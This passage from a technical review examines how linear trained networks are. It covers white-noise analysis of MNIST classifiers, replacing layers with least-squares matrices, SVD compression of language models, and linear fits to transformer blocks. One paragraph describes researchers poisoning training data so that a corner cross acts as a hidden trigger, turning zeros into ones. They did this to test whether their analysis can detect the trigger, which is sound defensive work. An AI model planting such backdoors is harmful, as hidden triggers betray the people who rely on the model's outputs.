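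Chichilnisky recorded from cells in monkey retinas that send signals to the brain. One cell's average was a bright spot with a faint dark ring, which means it tended to fire after the centre of its region became brighter than the surroundings. The average faded to zero about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so earlier light had no measurable effect.

COPI's pictures lack this guarantee for two reasons. First, decorrelating images of handwritten digits does not make them equally likely in every direction. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) notes that whitening makes the method valid for stimuli whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, but the dig
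images are not distributed this way. Second, a unit several layers deep usually depends on more than one weighted sum of the pixels.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to artificial networks, where a million trials take minutes. They gave a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that classified 99.2 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. They then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit, in effect treating each classification as a spike.

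The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The same method applied to logistic regression produced averages that did not look like digits. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features in the way human vision does. But they also used each set of averages as a simple classifier, assigning a test digit to the class whose picture had the largest product with it, and the recognisable pictures did worse:

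| Pictures used to classify MNIST digits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

So how much a picture looks like a digit is a poor guide to how useful it is for recognising one.

The averages also depend on the choice of noise. The network classified most of the white-noise images as 8s, so the averages describe its behaviour on images very unlike those it was trained on. When Borji and Lin built the noise from components of the training images, the averages looked more like digits and their accuracy as classifiers rose to 35.5 per cent. Some of that resemblance may come from the noise, which already contained digit-like structure.

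On CIFAR-10, the averages did not resemble the classes. For ResNet-152, a large network trained on ImageNet, 564 of the 1,000 classes had no examples among a million noise images.

Borji and Lin got a more convincing result from networks they had deliberately corrupted. They added a small cross to the corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those images as ones. The resulting network worked almost perfectly on normal digits, but its noise averages showed where the cross was. They knew what the averages should contain, so they could check whether the method worked.

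### What an average picture hides

A unit that responds strongly to the image can still have a blank picture if its response is symmetric, as with the absolute value. Simoncelli and colleagues give the example of complex cells in the visual cortex, which a standard model describes as adding the squares of two weighted sums.

Different units can also have the same picture. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables that measure how well an image matches two shapes. One unit computes their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Another computes the larger of the two, so it responds when either shape is present:

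max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2

The last term is uncorrelated with both inputs, so both units have the row [0.5, 0.5]. They therefore have the same picture, a blend of the two shapes, which doesn't show whether a unit responds to the blend or to either shape on its own. But R² is 1 for the average and about 0.73 for the maximum, so a picture is much more informative with its row's R² beside it.

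Context can hide a response in a similar way. Suppose a stroke raises a unit's activation in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, depending on what else is present. Its average effect is zero, and so is its coefficient.

Neuroscientists deal with symmetric responses by looking at variance as well as the mean. Simoncelli and colleagues describe spike-triggered covariance, which compares the stimuli that preceded spikes with all the stimuli shown. A direction with unusually high variance before spikes tends to excite the neuron, whether the stimulus is positive or negative along it. Unusually low variance tends to indicate a direction that suppresses firing. The method is guaranteed to work only with Gaussian stimuli.

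### Linear and quadratic features from the weights

Belrose and Rigg carried both ideas over to networks with one hidden layer. For Gaussian inputs, the linear approximation that they get from Stein's lemma is, in matrix form,

B = W₂DW₁

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after the hidden layer, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the average slope of each hidden unit. In a ReLU network, the picture for an output is thus a sum of the hidden units' weight images, each multiplied by its output weight and by how often the unit is active. The inverse of Σ has cancelled out, although the inputs can be correlated.

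MNIST images are not Gaussian, so Belrose and Rigg modelled them as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real classes. The hidden units then have different average slopes for different digits, and the inverse no longer cancels. They combined the formulas for each class and solved an ordinary least-squares problem.

A quadratic approximation adds the squares and products of the pixels as inputs. With 784 pixels, there are 307,720 of these, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of an H100, a high-end graphics card. The number of operations needed to solve the least-squares problem directly grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels.

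If the pixels were independent standard normal variables, the problem would be easy. Every pixel and every product of two different pixels has variance 1, every square has variance 2, and all the covariances between them are zero. The covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, and each coefficient takes one division:

coefficient of xᵢxⱼ = Cov(f, xᵢxⱼ)

coefficient of xᵢ² = Cov(f, xᵢ²) / 2

This is the same decorrelation shortcut, applied to products of inputs. Decorrelating the pixels, as COPI does, would not be enough, because their products could still be correlated with one another.

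For a single ReLU with a standard normal input x, these formulas give

max(0, x) ≈ 0.20 + 0.5x + 0.20x²

Adding the squared term raises R² from 0.73 to 0.97, because it captures most of the symmetric part, |x|/2.

For MNIST, Belrose and Rigg started with the coefficients for standard normal inputs, then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture of ten Gaussians. This should bring the coefficients close to the true least-squares fit.

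Belrose and Rigg tracked both approximations while training a ReLU network on MNIST. Over the first few hundred steps, both approximations explained a growing share of the variance. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear fit began to worsen quickly, and it kept doing so until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit stayed almost as good as before and still explained more than 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training. They conclude that the network learns mainly linear features first and then largely quadratic ones.

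The early improvement disappeared when they compared the probabilities that the network and the approximations assign to the digits, instead of the raw outputs. They calculated all of these figures on samples from the Gaussian mixture, so the quadratic fit might be less accurate on real digits.

Belrose and Rigg drew pictures of the linear and quadratic parts for one class, the digit 3, over a much longer training run. The linear picture is the row of B for that class. The quadratic part has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix with one coefficient for each pair of pixels. Q's eigenvectors can also be drawn as images. An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue raises the score when the input matches either its image or the negative of that image, so it can show symmetric responses that are missing from B. Both kinds of picture looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000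 steps. After that, the network began to overfit and the quadratic pictures developed visible artefacts.

### Testing the features by removing them

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network depends on its linear features. B has ten rows, so it responds to at most ten independent directions among the 784 dimensions of the input. A singular value decomposition orders these directions by how strongly they affect the predictions. Let u₁ to u₁₀ be the directions, each of length one. Belrose and Rigg removed the first k of them from every test image x:

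x_new = x − Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ uⱼ(uⱼ · x)

They then gave the altered images, in which people could still read the digits, to the original network without retraining it. Removing four directions reduced its accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing all ten left it close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Once all ten directions are removed, the linear approximation gives the same output for every image, so it has to fail. The network could still have recognised digits from the other 774 dimensions, using the nonlinear part of its computation. The network's failure is therefore good evidence that it relies on the directions in B, and much better evidence than a picture that looks like a 3.

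The test would be stronger with a control. Belrose and Rigg do not report what happens after removing ten random directions, or the ten along which the images vary most. Removing random directions would probably make little difference, but removing the high-variance ones might also do considerable damage. The altered images are also unlike anything in the training set, which could explain some of the failure. Because the test removes directions shared by all ten outputs, it does not show that any single picture is accurate.

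One could test Ahmad and colleagues' pictures of hidden units in a similar way. For each unit, one could remove the direction of its row from the decorrelated images and measure how much less its activation varies. One could then compare this drop with the drop from removing the direction of another unit's row from the same layer. If a unit's activation varied as much as before when its own direction was removed, the unit would be responding mainly to something its picture does not show.

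## Can a small network's layers be replaced by the matrix?

A matrix that predicts a network's later activations can also take the place of the layers that compute them. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on networks they had trained with COPI. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the first and last layers to replace, and run the training set through the network without changing any weights.
2. For each image, record x, the decorrelated input to the first of these layers, and a, the activations of the last.
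3. Compute B from x and a with the diagonal shortcut.
4. Delete the chosen layers, but keep the R that produces x, and multiply x by B instead.

The remaining layers keep their weights without retraining. If the last replaced layer is the output layer, B produces the ten class scores directly. One pass through the data is enough to fit a matrix for every possible starting layer.

### Removing layers from the output backwards

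Ahmad and colleagues again used seven-layer networks for MNIST and five-layer networks for CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each. They first replaced the last layers with the matrix B, then extended the replacement towards the input. Accuracy stayed fairly high as long as the first layer remained, and on CIFAR-10 the test accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply once B replaced the first layer too.

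The choice of nonlinearity helped a little. These networks use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. The function equals 0.55x + 0.45|x|, so for a standard normal input the best linear fit has an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary ReLU.

But the later layers need not be close to linear for this experiment to succeed. The networks were trained to minimise the squared difference between their outputs y and the labels t, where t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Compare B with the matrix Bₜ that predicts the labels themselves from x by least squares. The difference between their predictions is the least-squares prediction of y − t, and such a prediction can't have a larger mean square than its target:

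⟨‖Bx − Bₜx‖²⟩ ≤ ⟨‖y − t‖²⟩

The right-hand side is the network's training loss. So if a network has almost memorised its training labels, B is almost the same as a linear classifier fitted to those labels, and the deleted layers hardly affect it. In that case, high accuracy after the replacement means the remaining layers already separate the classes well enough for a linear classifier. This fits the earlier evidence that probes did well long before the last layer.

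This would be easy to check by fitting Bₜ alongside B. If the two were equally accurate on test images, the later layers would have been useful only for training the earlier ones.

Reduced overfitting is a likely reason for the small improvement on CIFAR-10. The matrix has only ten rows and far fewer parameters than the layers it replaces, so it can't reproduce everything they have memorised about individual training images.

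### Why does replacing the first layer do so much damage?

Without the first layer, the network is only a linear classifier of pixels. *ProdSumNet* (2018) reports that such classifiers usually reach a test accuracy of about 92 per cent on MNIST, whereas the full COPI networks reached 98.3 per cent. B might do worse than 92 per cent, because least squares minimises the error across the ten scores rather than the number of images classified wrongly.

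Part of the drop could also come from the shortcut, because the pixels were hard to decorrelate and any remaining correlations distort B. Applying the full least-squares formula to the same networks would show how much of the drop comes from the shortcut and how much from losing the last nonlinear layer.

### Is it better than training a shallow network?

Replacing everything after the first layer with one matrix leaves an ordinary two-layer network with 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and ten outputs. One could train a network of that size directly, without training seven layers first.

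A compressed network should therefore have to beat a two-layer network trained from scratch with Adam, which did better than COPI at that depth.

Some evidence from other methods suggests that starting with a deep network can help. *Layer Folding* (2021) gradually makes some of a trained convolutional network's activations linear, then merges the layers on either side of them. This reduced a 56-layer residual network to ten layers, with 90.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The shortened networks were less accurate when trained from scratch. However, unlike in the COPI experiment, the remaining layers can adapt, because *Layer Folding* continues to train the network while removing the nonlinearities.

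### Counting the parameters

The seven-layer MNIST network has 784 × 500 = 392,000 weights in its first layer, 250,000 in each of the next five, and 5,000 in its output layer, for a total of 1,647,000. A matrix from any hidden layer to the ten outputs has 5,000 entries, so each of the five middle layers it replaces reduces the count by 250,000.

| Layers kept | Layers replaced by B | Numbers to store |
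|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | none | 1,647,000 |
| 1–5 | 6–7 | 1,397,000 |
| 1–4 | 5–7 | 1,147,000 |
| 1–3 | 4–7 | 897,000 |
| 1–2 | 3–7 | 647,000 |
| 1 | 2–7 | 397,000 |
| none | 1–7 | 7,840 |

Keeping only the first layer makes the network about four times smaller. Processing an image also takes about a quarter as many multiplications, because the network uses each weight once per image.

The table leaves out the decorrelating matrices, which together have 2,114,656 entries, more than the weights. They are needed during training but not afterwards. With y₀ for the pixels, the compressed network computes

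BR₂ φ(W₁R₁y₀)

where R₁ and R₂ belong to the first two layers. Merging each R into the matrix that follows it, as Dalm and colleagues do, gives W₁R₁ and BR₂. These products have the same shapes as W₁ and B, so the network needs exactly 397,000 numbers.

The original network can be merged too, so 1,647,000 is the right number to compare with. Including its R matrices in the count would make the compression appear to be more than ninefold.

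The saving depends heavily on the network's shape. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so a five-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer would have 1,536,000 weights in its first layer alone. Replacing everything after that layer would reduce the total by only about a third, from 2,291,000 to 1,541,000.

### Making the matrix smaller

Approximating B as the product of two thin matrices compresses it further. If B has K rows and M columns, a K × r matrix and an r × M matrix together contain r(K + M) numbers instead of KM. Their product has rank at most r, so its outputs depend on just r weighted sums of the inputs.

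The standard way to find such an approximation is a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, and truncation keeps the r largest. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank r has a smaller total squared difference from the original entries.

But small differences in the entries matter less than small errors in the outputs. If B′ is the smaller matrix, its mean squared error is

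⟨‖y − B′x‖²⟩ = ⟨‖y − Bx‖²⟩ + ⟨‖(B − B′)x‖²⟩

The cross term vanishes because the residual y − Bx is uncorrelated with x. The first term on the right is the error that B already makes, so only the second depends on B′. For decorrelated inputs with diagonal second-moment matrix D, the second term equals

‖(B − B′)D^(1/2)‖²

An error in the coefficients of input j therefore counts in proportion to that input's mean square. When the inputs are whitened, D is the identity, and truncating B itself is optimal. Otherwise, the matrix to truncate is BD^(1/2), whose columns are the columns of B multiplied by the root mean squares of the inputs. Multiplying the result by D^(−1/2) undoes the scaling:

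B′ = SVDᵣ(BD^(1/2)) D^(−1/2)

where SVDᵣ keeps the r largest pieces. Because of the split above, this B′ is also the best rank-r approximation of the network's own outputs, not just of B's predictions.

Suppose a network has two inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, and its two outputs are x₁ and 3x₂. B has 1 and 3 on its diagonal, so plain truncation to rank one keeps the 3 and drops the 1. This preserves an output variance of 0.09 out of 1.09, for an R² of 0.08. After scaling by the inputs' standard deviations, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.3, so truncation keeps the first output and R² is 0.92.

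The decorrelating matrix R can still be absorbed into the factors. If B′ = PQ, then B′R = P(QR), and QR has the same shape as Q. But B has to be truncated before it is multiplied by R, because the columns of BR correspond to the original correlated inputs, for which scaling by D^(1/2) is wrong.

In the smallest MNIST network with a hidden layer, truncating B saves almost nothing. B has only ten rows, so reducing its rank to five would save just 2,450 of the network's 397,000 numbers. The first layer's weights, W₁, account for 392,000 of them. W₁ also acts on decorrelated inputs, so the same method applies. Reducing it to rank 100 would leave 128,400 numbers in that layer, making the whole network about three times smaller again.

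The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the singular values of W₁D^(1/2). Changing W₁ would also change the inputs to B, so B should then be refitted. This refit should use the full formula because the new inputs may no longer be decorrelated.

For the linear classifier with 7,840 entries, reducing the number of inputs works better than reducing the rank. *ProdSumNet* describes each MNIST image by the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which represents the image as a sum of wave patterns. A linear classifier trained on about a tenth of the coefficients was about as accurate as one trained on all the pixels.

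### The same correction in language models

Researchers who compress language models use a similar correction on individual weight matrices. *ASVD* (2023) multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a number based on the average absolute value of the corresponding input, then truncates. *BitStack* (2024) uses the square root of each input's sum of squares, which equals D^(1/2) up to a constant factor.

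Both scalings are diagonal, so they don't account for the correlations between inputs in an ordinary language model. For example, if two inputs have variance one and an average product of 0.9, and B is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, scaling by D^(1/2) changes nothing. Both singular values are 1, so truncation to rank one can keep any direction. It could keep the difference between the inputs, which carries 5 per cent of the variance, and discard the sum, which carries 95 per cent.

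The solution is to replace D^(1/2) by a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, which is D^(1/2) itself when the inputs are decorrelated. *SVD-LLM* (2024) obtains L from a Cholesky factorisation, and *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proves that truncating the weight matrix times L, then multiplying by L⁻¹, gives the smallest output error for a given rank. This method is still a common starting point. For example, *GA-SVD* (2026) first compresses a model with it, then adjusts the result using text that the compressed model generates.

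*AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) reports the correction's effect on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The original model has a perplexity of 5.68 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text.

| Scaling before truncation | Perplexity, 80% of parameters kept | Perplexity, 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 20,000 | about 500,000 |
| Diagonal, as in *ASVD* | 11.14 | 1,407 |
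| Full matrix L | 7.89 | 13.11 |

The last two rows differ in more than how they treat correlations, because *ASVD* doesn't scale by the root mean square and also sets a separate rank for each layer. But the first row is strong evidence that plain truncation works badly when input variances differ a lot.

Even the optimal truncation only minimises the error in a layer's outputs, which does not necessarily preserve the model's performance. *Zero Sum SVD* therefore chooses which singular values to drop by estimating how much each contributes to the loss. An MNIST classifier has the same problem, because an error that changes which digit scores highest matters more than a larger error that doesn't.

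### Missing comparisons

Ahmad and colleagues did not apply ordinary least squares to a normally trained network, so we can't tell from their experiment whether decorrelated training makes layers easier to replace. With 500 inputs and ten outputs, the full least-squares formula would take well under a second on a modern processor. Normally trained networks can tolerate some replacements of this kind. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) replaced the last block of a small vision transformer with a least-squares matrix, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 73.85 to 73.78 per cent.

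The experiments also did not compare the method with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Fitting B is a restricted form of distillation that keeps the first layer fixed and changes only the final matrix. Training both layers of the small network to match the original outputs could reduce the error on the training images further, or at worst leave it the same, without adding parameters. However, fitting B takes only one pass through the data, and the result would also be a good starting point for distillation.

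There is also no comparison with pruning, which removes individual weights or whole units. Results from language models suggest that matrix approximations would not necessarily do better than pruning. On LLaMA-2-7B with 60 per cent of the parameters kept, Sinha and Fleuret list a 37.5 per cent drop in average accuracy for *SVD-LLM*, compared with drops of 18 to 25 per cent for four pruning methods. Their own method, which also trains the compressed layers of each block together, had a drop of 19.8 per cent.

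The COPI experiment included only fully connected networks. In a convolutional network, an unrestricted matrix could be much larger than the layers it replaces, because it can't reuse weights across positions in the image as a convolution does. An early layer of ResNet-18 produces 64 channels of 56 by 56 values, or 200,704 numbers per image. A matrix mapping these numbers to the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have about 200 million entries, while the entire network has fewer than 12 million parameters. Starting from a smaller layer or using a matrix of very low rank could avoid this increase.

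Transformers avoid this problem because one matrix of moderate size can replace a feedforward block for every token. Ahmad and colleagues did not test transformers either.

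## How close to linear are the layers of trained language models?

A language model carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through all of its layers. In most models, each layer first adds to this vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a feedforward block, which depends only on the token's own vector.

### Measuring one block at a time

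Whipp ran Wikipedia text through three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and recorded the inputs and outputs of each feedforward block for at least 15,000 tokens. For each block, Whipp used the exact least-squares formula to fit the best affine map to 80 per cent of the tokens, and measured its R² on the other 20 per cent. Whipp then replaced the block with the map, changed nothing else, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

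All three models have 12 blocks and a stream of 768 numbers, so the map has 590,592 parameters, compared with 4.7 million in a GPT-2 block and 7.1 million in a llama-160m block. The table gives R² for every block, numbered from zero.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
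| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

R² doesn't follow the same pattern with depth in every model. The activation function doesn't predict R² either, since GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, but have very different R² values across their layers.

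Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". Peter Balogh, in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, also found large differences between the GPT-2 and Pythia families but attributes them to architecture. In Pythia, attention and the feedforward block run in parallel on the same residual stream, whereas in GPT-2 the feedforward block comes after attention. The families also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Training several copies of one architecture from different random starting weights would help, because architecture could not explain any differences between their profiles.

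The profiles barely depend on the text. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the new R² values correlated with the originals at 0.95 to 0.99. The values for individual blocks are less certain. Block 10 of GPT-2 has an R² of 0.67 in the table, 0.74 in a run with more tokens, and 0.43 in a cross-validation that held out each fifth of the data in turn. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.43, because estimating 769 coefficients per output from 12,000 tokens should raise the held-out error by only about 7 per cent. A few extreme tokens could explain it, since R² weights outputs by their variance.

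### One direction can produce a high R²

GPT-2's block 2 has the highest R² of all 36 blocks, 0.996, but the median R² of its individual outputs is 0.16. Whipp also found that a rank-one least-squares matrix is enough to reach 90 per cent of this block's full R², so a single direction in the output accounts for nearly all of the score. If every other direction had an R² of 0.16, the dominant one would need to account for about 99.5 per cent of the variance.

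Pythia's block 0 has a slightly lower R² of 0.92, but its linearity is much broader. Its median R² is 0.89, and a matrix needs rank 376 to reach 90 per cent of the full R².

The dominant directions probably come from a handful of enormous values in the stream, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA-2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values are this large, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early blocks add these values to the stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding their opposites. Feedforward blocks are the main source. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same pattern in the newer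 Qwen3-4B, where the values first appear in a single layer.

Such values can bring R² close to 1 even when a map explains none of the variation at the other tokens. Whipp's texts are 128 tokens long. Suppose an output equals 1,000 at the first token and varies around zero with variance 1 at the other 127. Its overall variance is then about 7,750, and a map that returns 1,000 for first tokens and zero for all others has an R² of 0.9999.

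This would explain why the blocks whose R² depends on a few directions are mostly near the start or end of the models. Refitting the matrices without the first token of each text would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The huge values matter to the model, but mainly as constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, its perplexity became infinite, but it stayed at 5.47 when they fixed the same four at their average values.

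### Why can a good fit ruin the model?

A linear fit to block 0 of llama-160m has an R² of 0.96. This high value is not due to a single direction, since the effective rank is 193. Yet replacing the block with the linear fit adds 76 points to a perplexity of about 41. Block 3 has an R² of 0.98, and replacing it adds 40 points. GPT-2's block 0 has a lower R² of 0.79, but replacing it adds only 2.6 points.

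R² measures the size of the error, while the damage also depends on its direction. If the replacement changes a block's output by e, the loss changes by approximately

gᵀe + ½eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. R² depends only on the average of eᵀe, so it treats all directions alike. A small error in a direction to which later layers are sensitive can do more harm than a large error elsewhere.

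Whipp found that adding a small quadratic term to the matrix for llama's block 0 raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the resulting increase in perplexity from 76 points to 43. Across the 36 blocks, such terms typically raised R² by less than 0.01, so they recover little of what the matrices miss. But the terms were restricted to rank 16, whereas a full quadratic fit would have 295,296 squares and products per output, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of quadratic structure that Belrose and Rigg found in a digit classifier.

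Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested the link between variance and performance by deleting directions from GPT-2's stream. After block 3, two of the 768 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance. Keeping only the largest directions in layers 3 to 8 had these effects:

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
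| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. An R² of 0.99 therefore guarantees very little by itself.

The size of the error is more informative when comparing tokens within one model. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted a separate small map around each token's vector, using its nearest neighbours, and then ran the model with the approximated vectors. The rank correlation between a token's error and the change in the model's predictions averaged 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. These results are compatible with Whipp's because Yoo fitted local maps rather than one matrix for the whole dataset, and Whipp compares blocks rather than tokens.

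### Gradient training can make a linear block look nonlinear

Training the replacement matrix by gradient descent may give a much lower R² than computing it with the exact formula. For GPT-2's block 1, Whipp reached only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps of gradient descent, while the exact formula gives 0.95. The gap arises because the covariance matrix of the inputs has a condition number of about 3 × 10⁷.

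In least squares, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector of Σ by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the variance in that direction and η is the learning rate. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λ for the largest λ. If η is half that limit, then in a direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, gradient descent removes only 26 per cent of the error in 3,000 steps but more than 99 per cent in 50,000. Whipp estimates that the trained matrix needs about 50,000 steps. The directions with the least variance would take tens of millions of steps, but they contribute little to the output.

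Whitening the inputs would remove the problem, but the closed-form solution makes that unnecessary. Any study that trains its linear baseline should compare it with the closed-form solution before calling a block nonlinear.

### The perplexity cost in six models

Balogh used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to fit matrices to feedforward blocks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, then replaced one block at a time with its matrix. The table gives the increase in perplexity for the tested blocks whose replacement raised it least and most. It omits GPT-2 Medium's first block, and the three smaller Pythia models have results for only five or six blocks each.

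| Model | Cheapest block | Most expensive block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

Replacing most blocks with a matrix hurts performance only a little, and in Pythia-2.8B only the first block causes a very large drop. Some of the drop may come from fitting the matrices to too little data. Each block in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 inputs, so a fit to 10,000 tokens could have an error about a third larger than that of the best possible matrix.

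Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160m, so their results can be roughly compared. For block 2, Balogh's percentage corresponds to about 53 points of perplexity, and Whipp found 56. For block 0, the figures are about 8 and 52. The studies used different samples and text lengths, but it isn't clear why those differences would affect block 0 so much more than block 2. A single figure for how much replacing a block raises perplexity is therefore not very reliable.

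### Choosing between the matrix and the block for each token

Replacing a block with a matrix harms a minority of tokens much more than the rest. For one middle block of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that the matrix raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that linear fits to some layers of OPT-1.3B had unusually large errors on a few tokens.

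Balogh therefore trained a gate to send each token either to the matrix or to the full block. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the block's input. In GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25 to 56 per cent of tokens to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because if using the matrix for every token raises perplexity by 2 per cent, using it for a random 40 per cent should raise it by about 0.8 per cent. The gates' predictions were also weak, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Four of 23 gated blocks lowered GPT-2 Medium's perplexity, by at most 0.1 per cent. Balogh chose the best of four gate designs for each block, so some of these small gains could be due to chance.

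Using gates in all 23 blocks would save an estimated 21 per cent of the model's computation, but Balogh does not give the perplexity with all of them active at once.

Balogh found that a list of tokens that need the full block, though simpler to use, did not carry over well to other text. The list had 221 tokens on which the matrix did badly on average. In different Wikipedia articles, 149 of these tokens appeared, but only 47 still belonged on the list, and for 40 the matrix did better than the block. The correlation between how much worse the matrix did than the block on each token, on average, in the original text and in the new articles was 0.04. For fiction it was −0.06.

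These correlations cover only tokens chosen because the linear approximation did badly on them, some seen as few as ten times, so the correlations would be low even if token identity had a modest effect. The lists clearly don't transfer, but Balogh's stronger claim that token identity adds nothing is less secure. In the last block, a gate using only the token's embedding had an AUC of 0.567, and one using only the contribution of context had 0.605. Balogh's table also includes a predictor labelled "token type", which the text does not define, with an AUC of 0.607.

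### Does fine-tuning repair the damage?

Balogh next replaced several feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Medium with fixed matrices, starting in the middle, and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was the same as the original model's, 27.17, with five blocks replaced, but 72 per cent higher with 12 replaced.

In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced four blocks and fine-tuned the model on much more Wikipedia text. The changes below are relative to the original model's perplexity on Wikipedia.

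| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four matrices, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% |
| Four matrices, more fine-tuning | −13.5% |
| No matrices, fine-tuning only | −14.8% |
| Four gated blocks, fine-tuning | −17.3% |

Balogh concludes that the nonlinear blocks were "actively harmful". The results with fixed matrices don't support this, because the model did better when it was fine-tuned with its blocks intact. Only the gated version beat that fine-tuned model, and it keeps the original blocks and mixes their outputs with those of the matrices. The gains were also specific to Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, a test made from passages of fiction, perplexity rose by 38.6 per cent with four matrices and by 19.7 per cent with gates.

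Whipp's results call for caution for the same reason. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the matrix that replaced GPT-2's block 1 gave a perplexity 6.9 points lower than the original model's, but fine-tuning the original block in the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

### Whole layers of Mistral 7B

Salfati fitted a matrix to everything a layer adds to the stream, including the output of attention. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, R² rose with depth:

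| Layer | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

Salfati interprets this as a shift from nonlinear processing in early layers to nearly linear processing in late ones, but the low R² in layer 0 is partly due to missing information. The input to layer 0 is only the token's embedding, which is the same in every context, while what attention adds depends on the surrounding words. No function of the embedding alone, linear or nonlinear, could predict how that addition varies with context.

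The middle values are also hard to interpret. Salfati describes the linearity as measured on the calibration data, which had 8,192 tokens. With 4,096 inputs, ordinary least squares fitted to that many tokens would explain about half the variance of pure noise on those same tokens. Salfati's fit penalises large coefficients, which reduces this effect, but the paper doesn't give the size of the penalty.

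The evidence is stronger for the last layer. Replacing it with a rank-773 matrix, which cut its parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million, raised perplexity on held-out text by 1.71 points from a baseline of about 11. Deleting only the layer's feedforward block raised perplexity by 3.05 points, and replacing that block with its average output raised it by 4.51. The matrix therefore contributes something useful that a constant could not.

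Replacing five layers one after another raised perplexity by 151 points and lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.60. Each matrix introduces an error that residual connections carry into all later layers. The error changes the distribution of those layers' inputs, which also changes the best matrix for each layer. Balogh's models withstood several replacements because fine-tuning let the other layers adapt and their attention steps stayed in place.

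### The "secretly linear" claim of 2024

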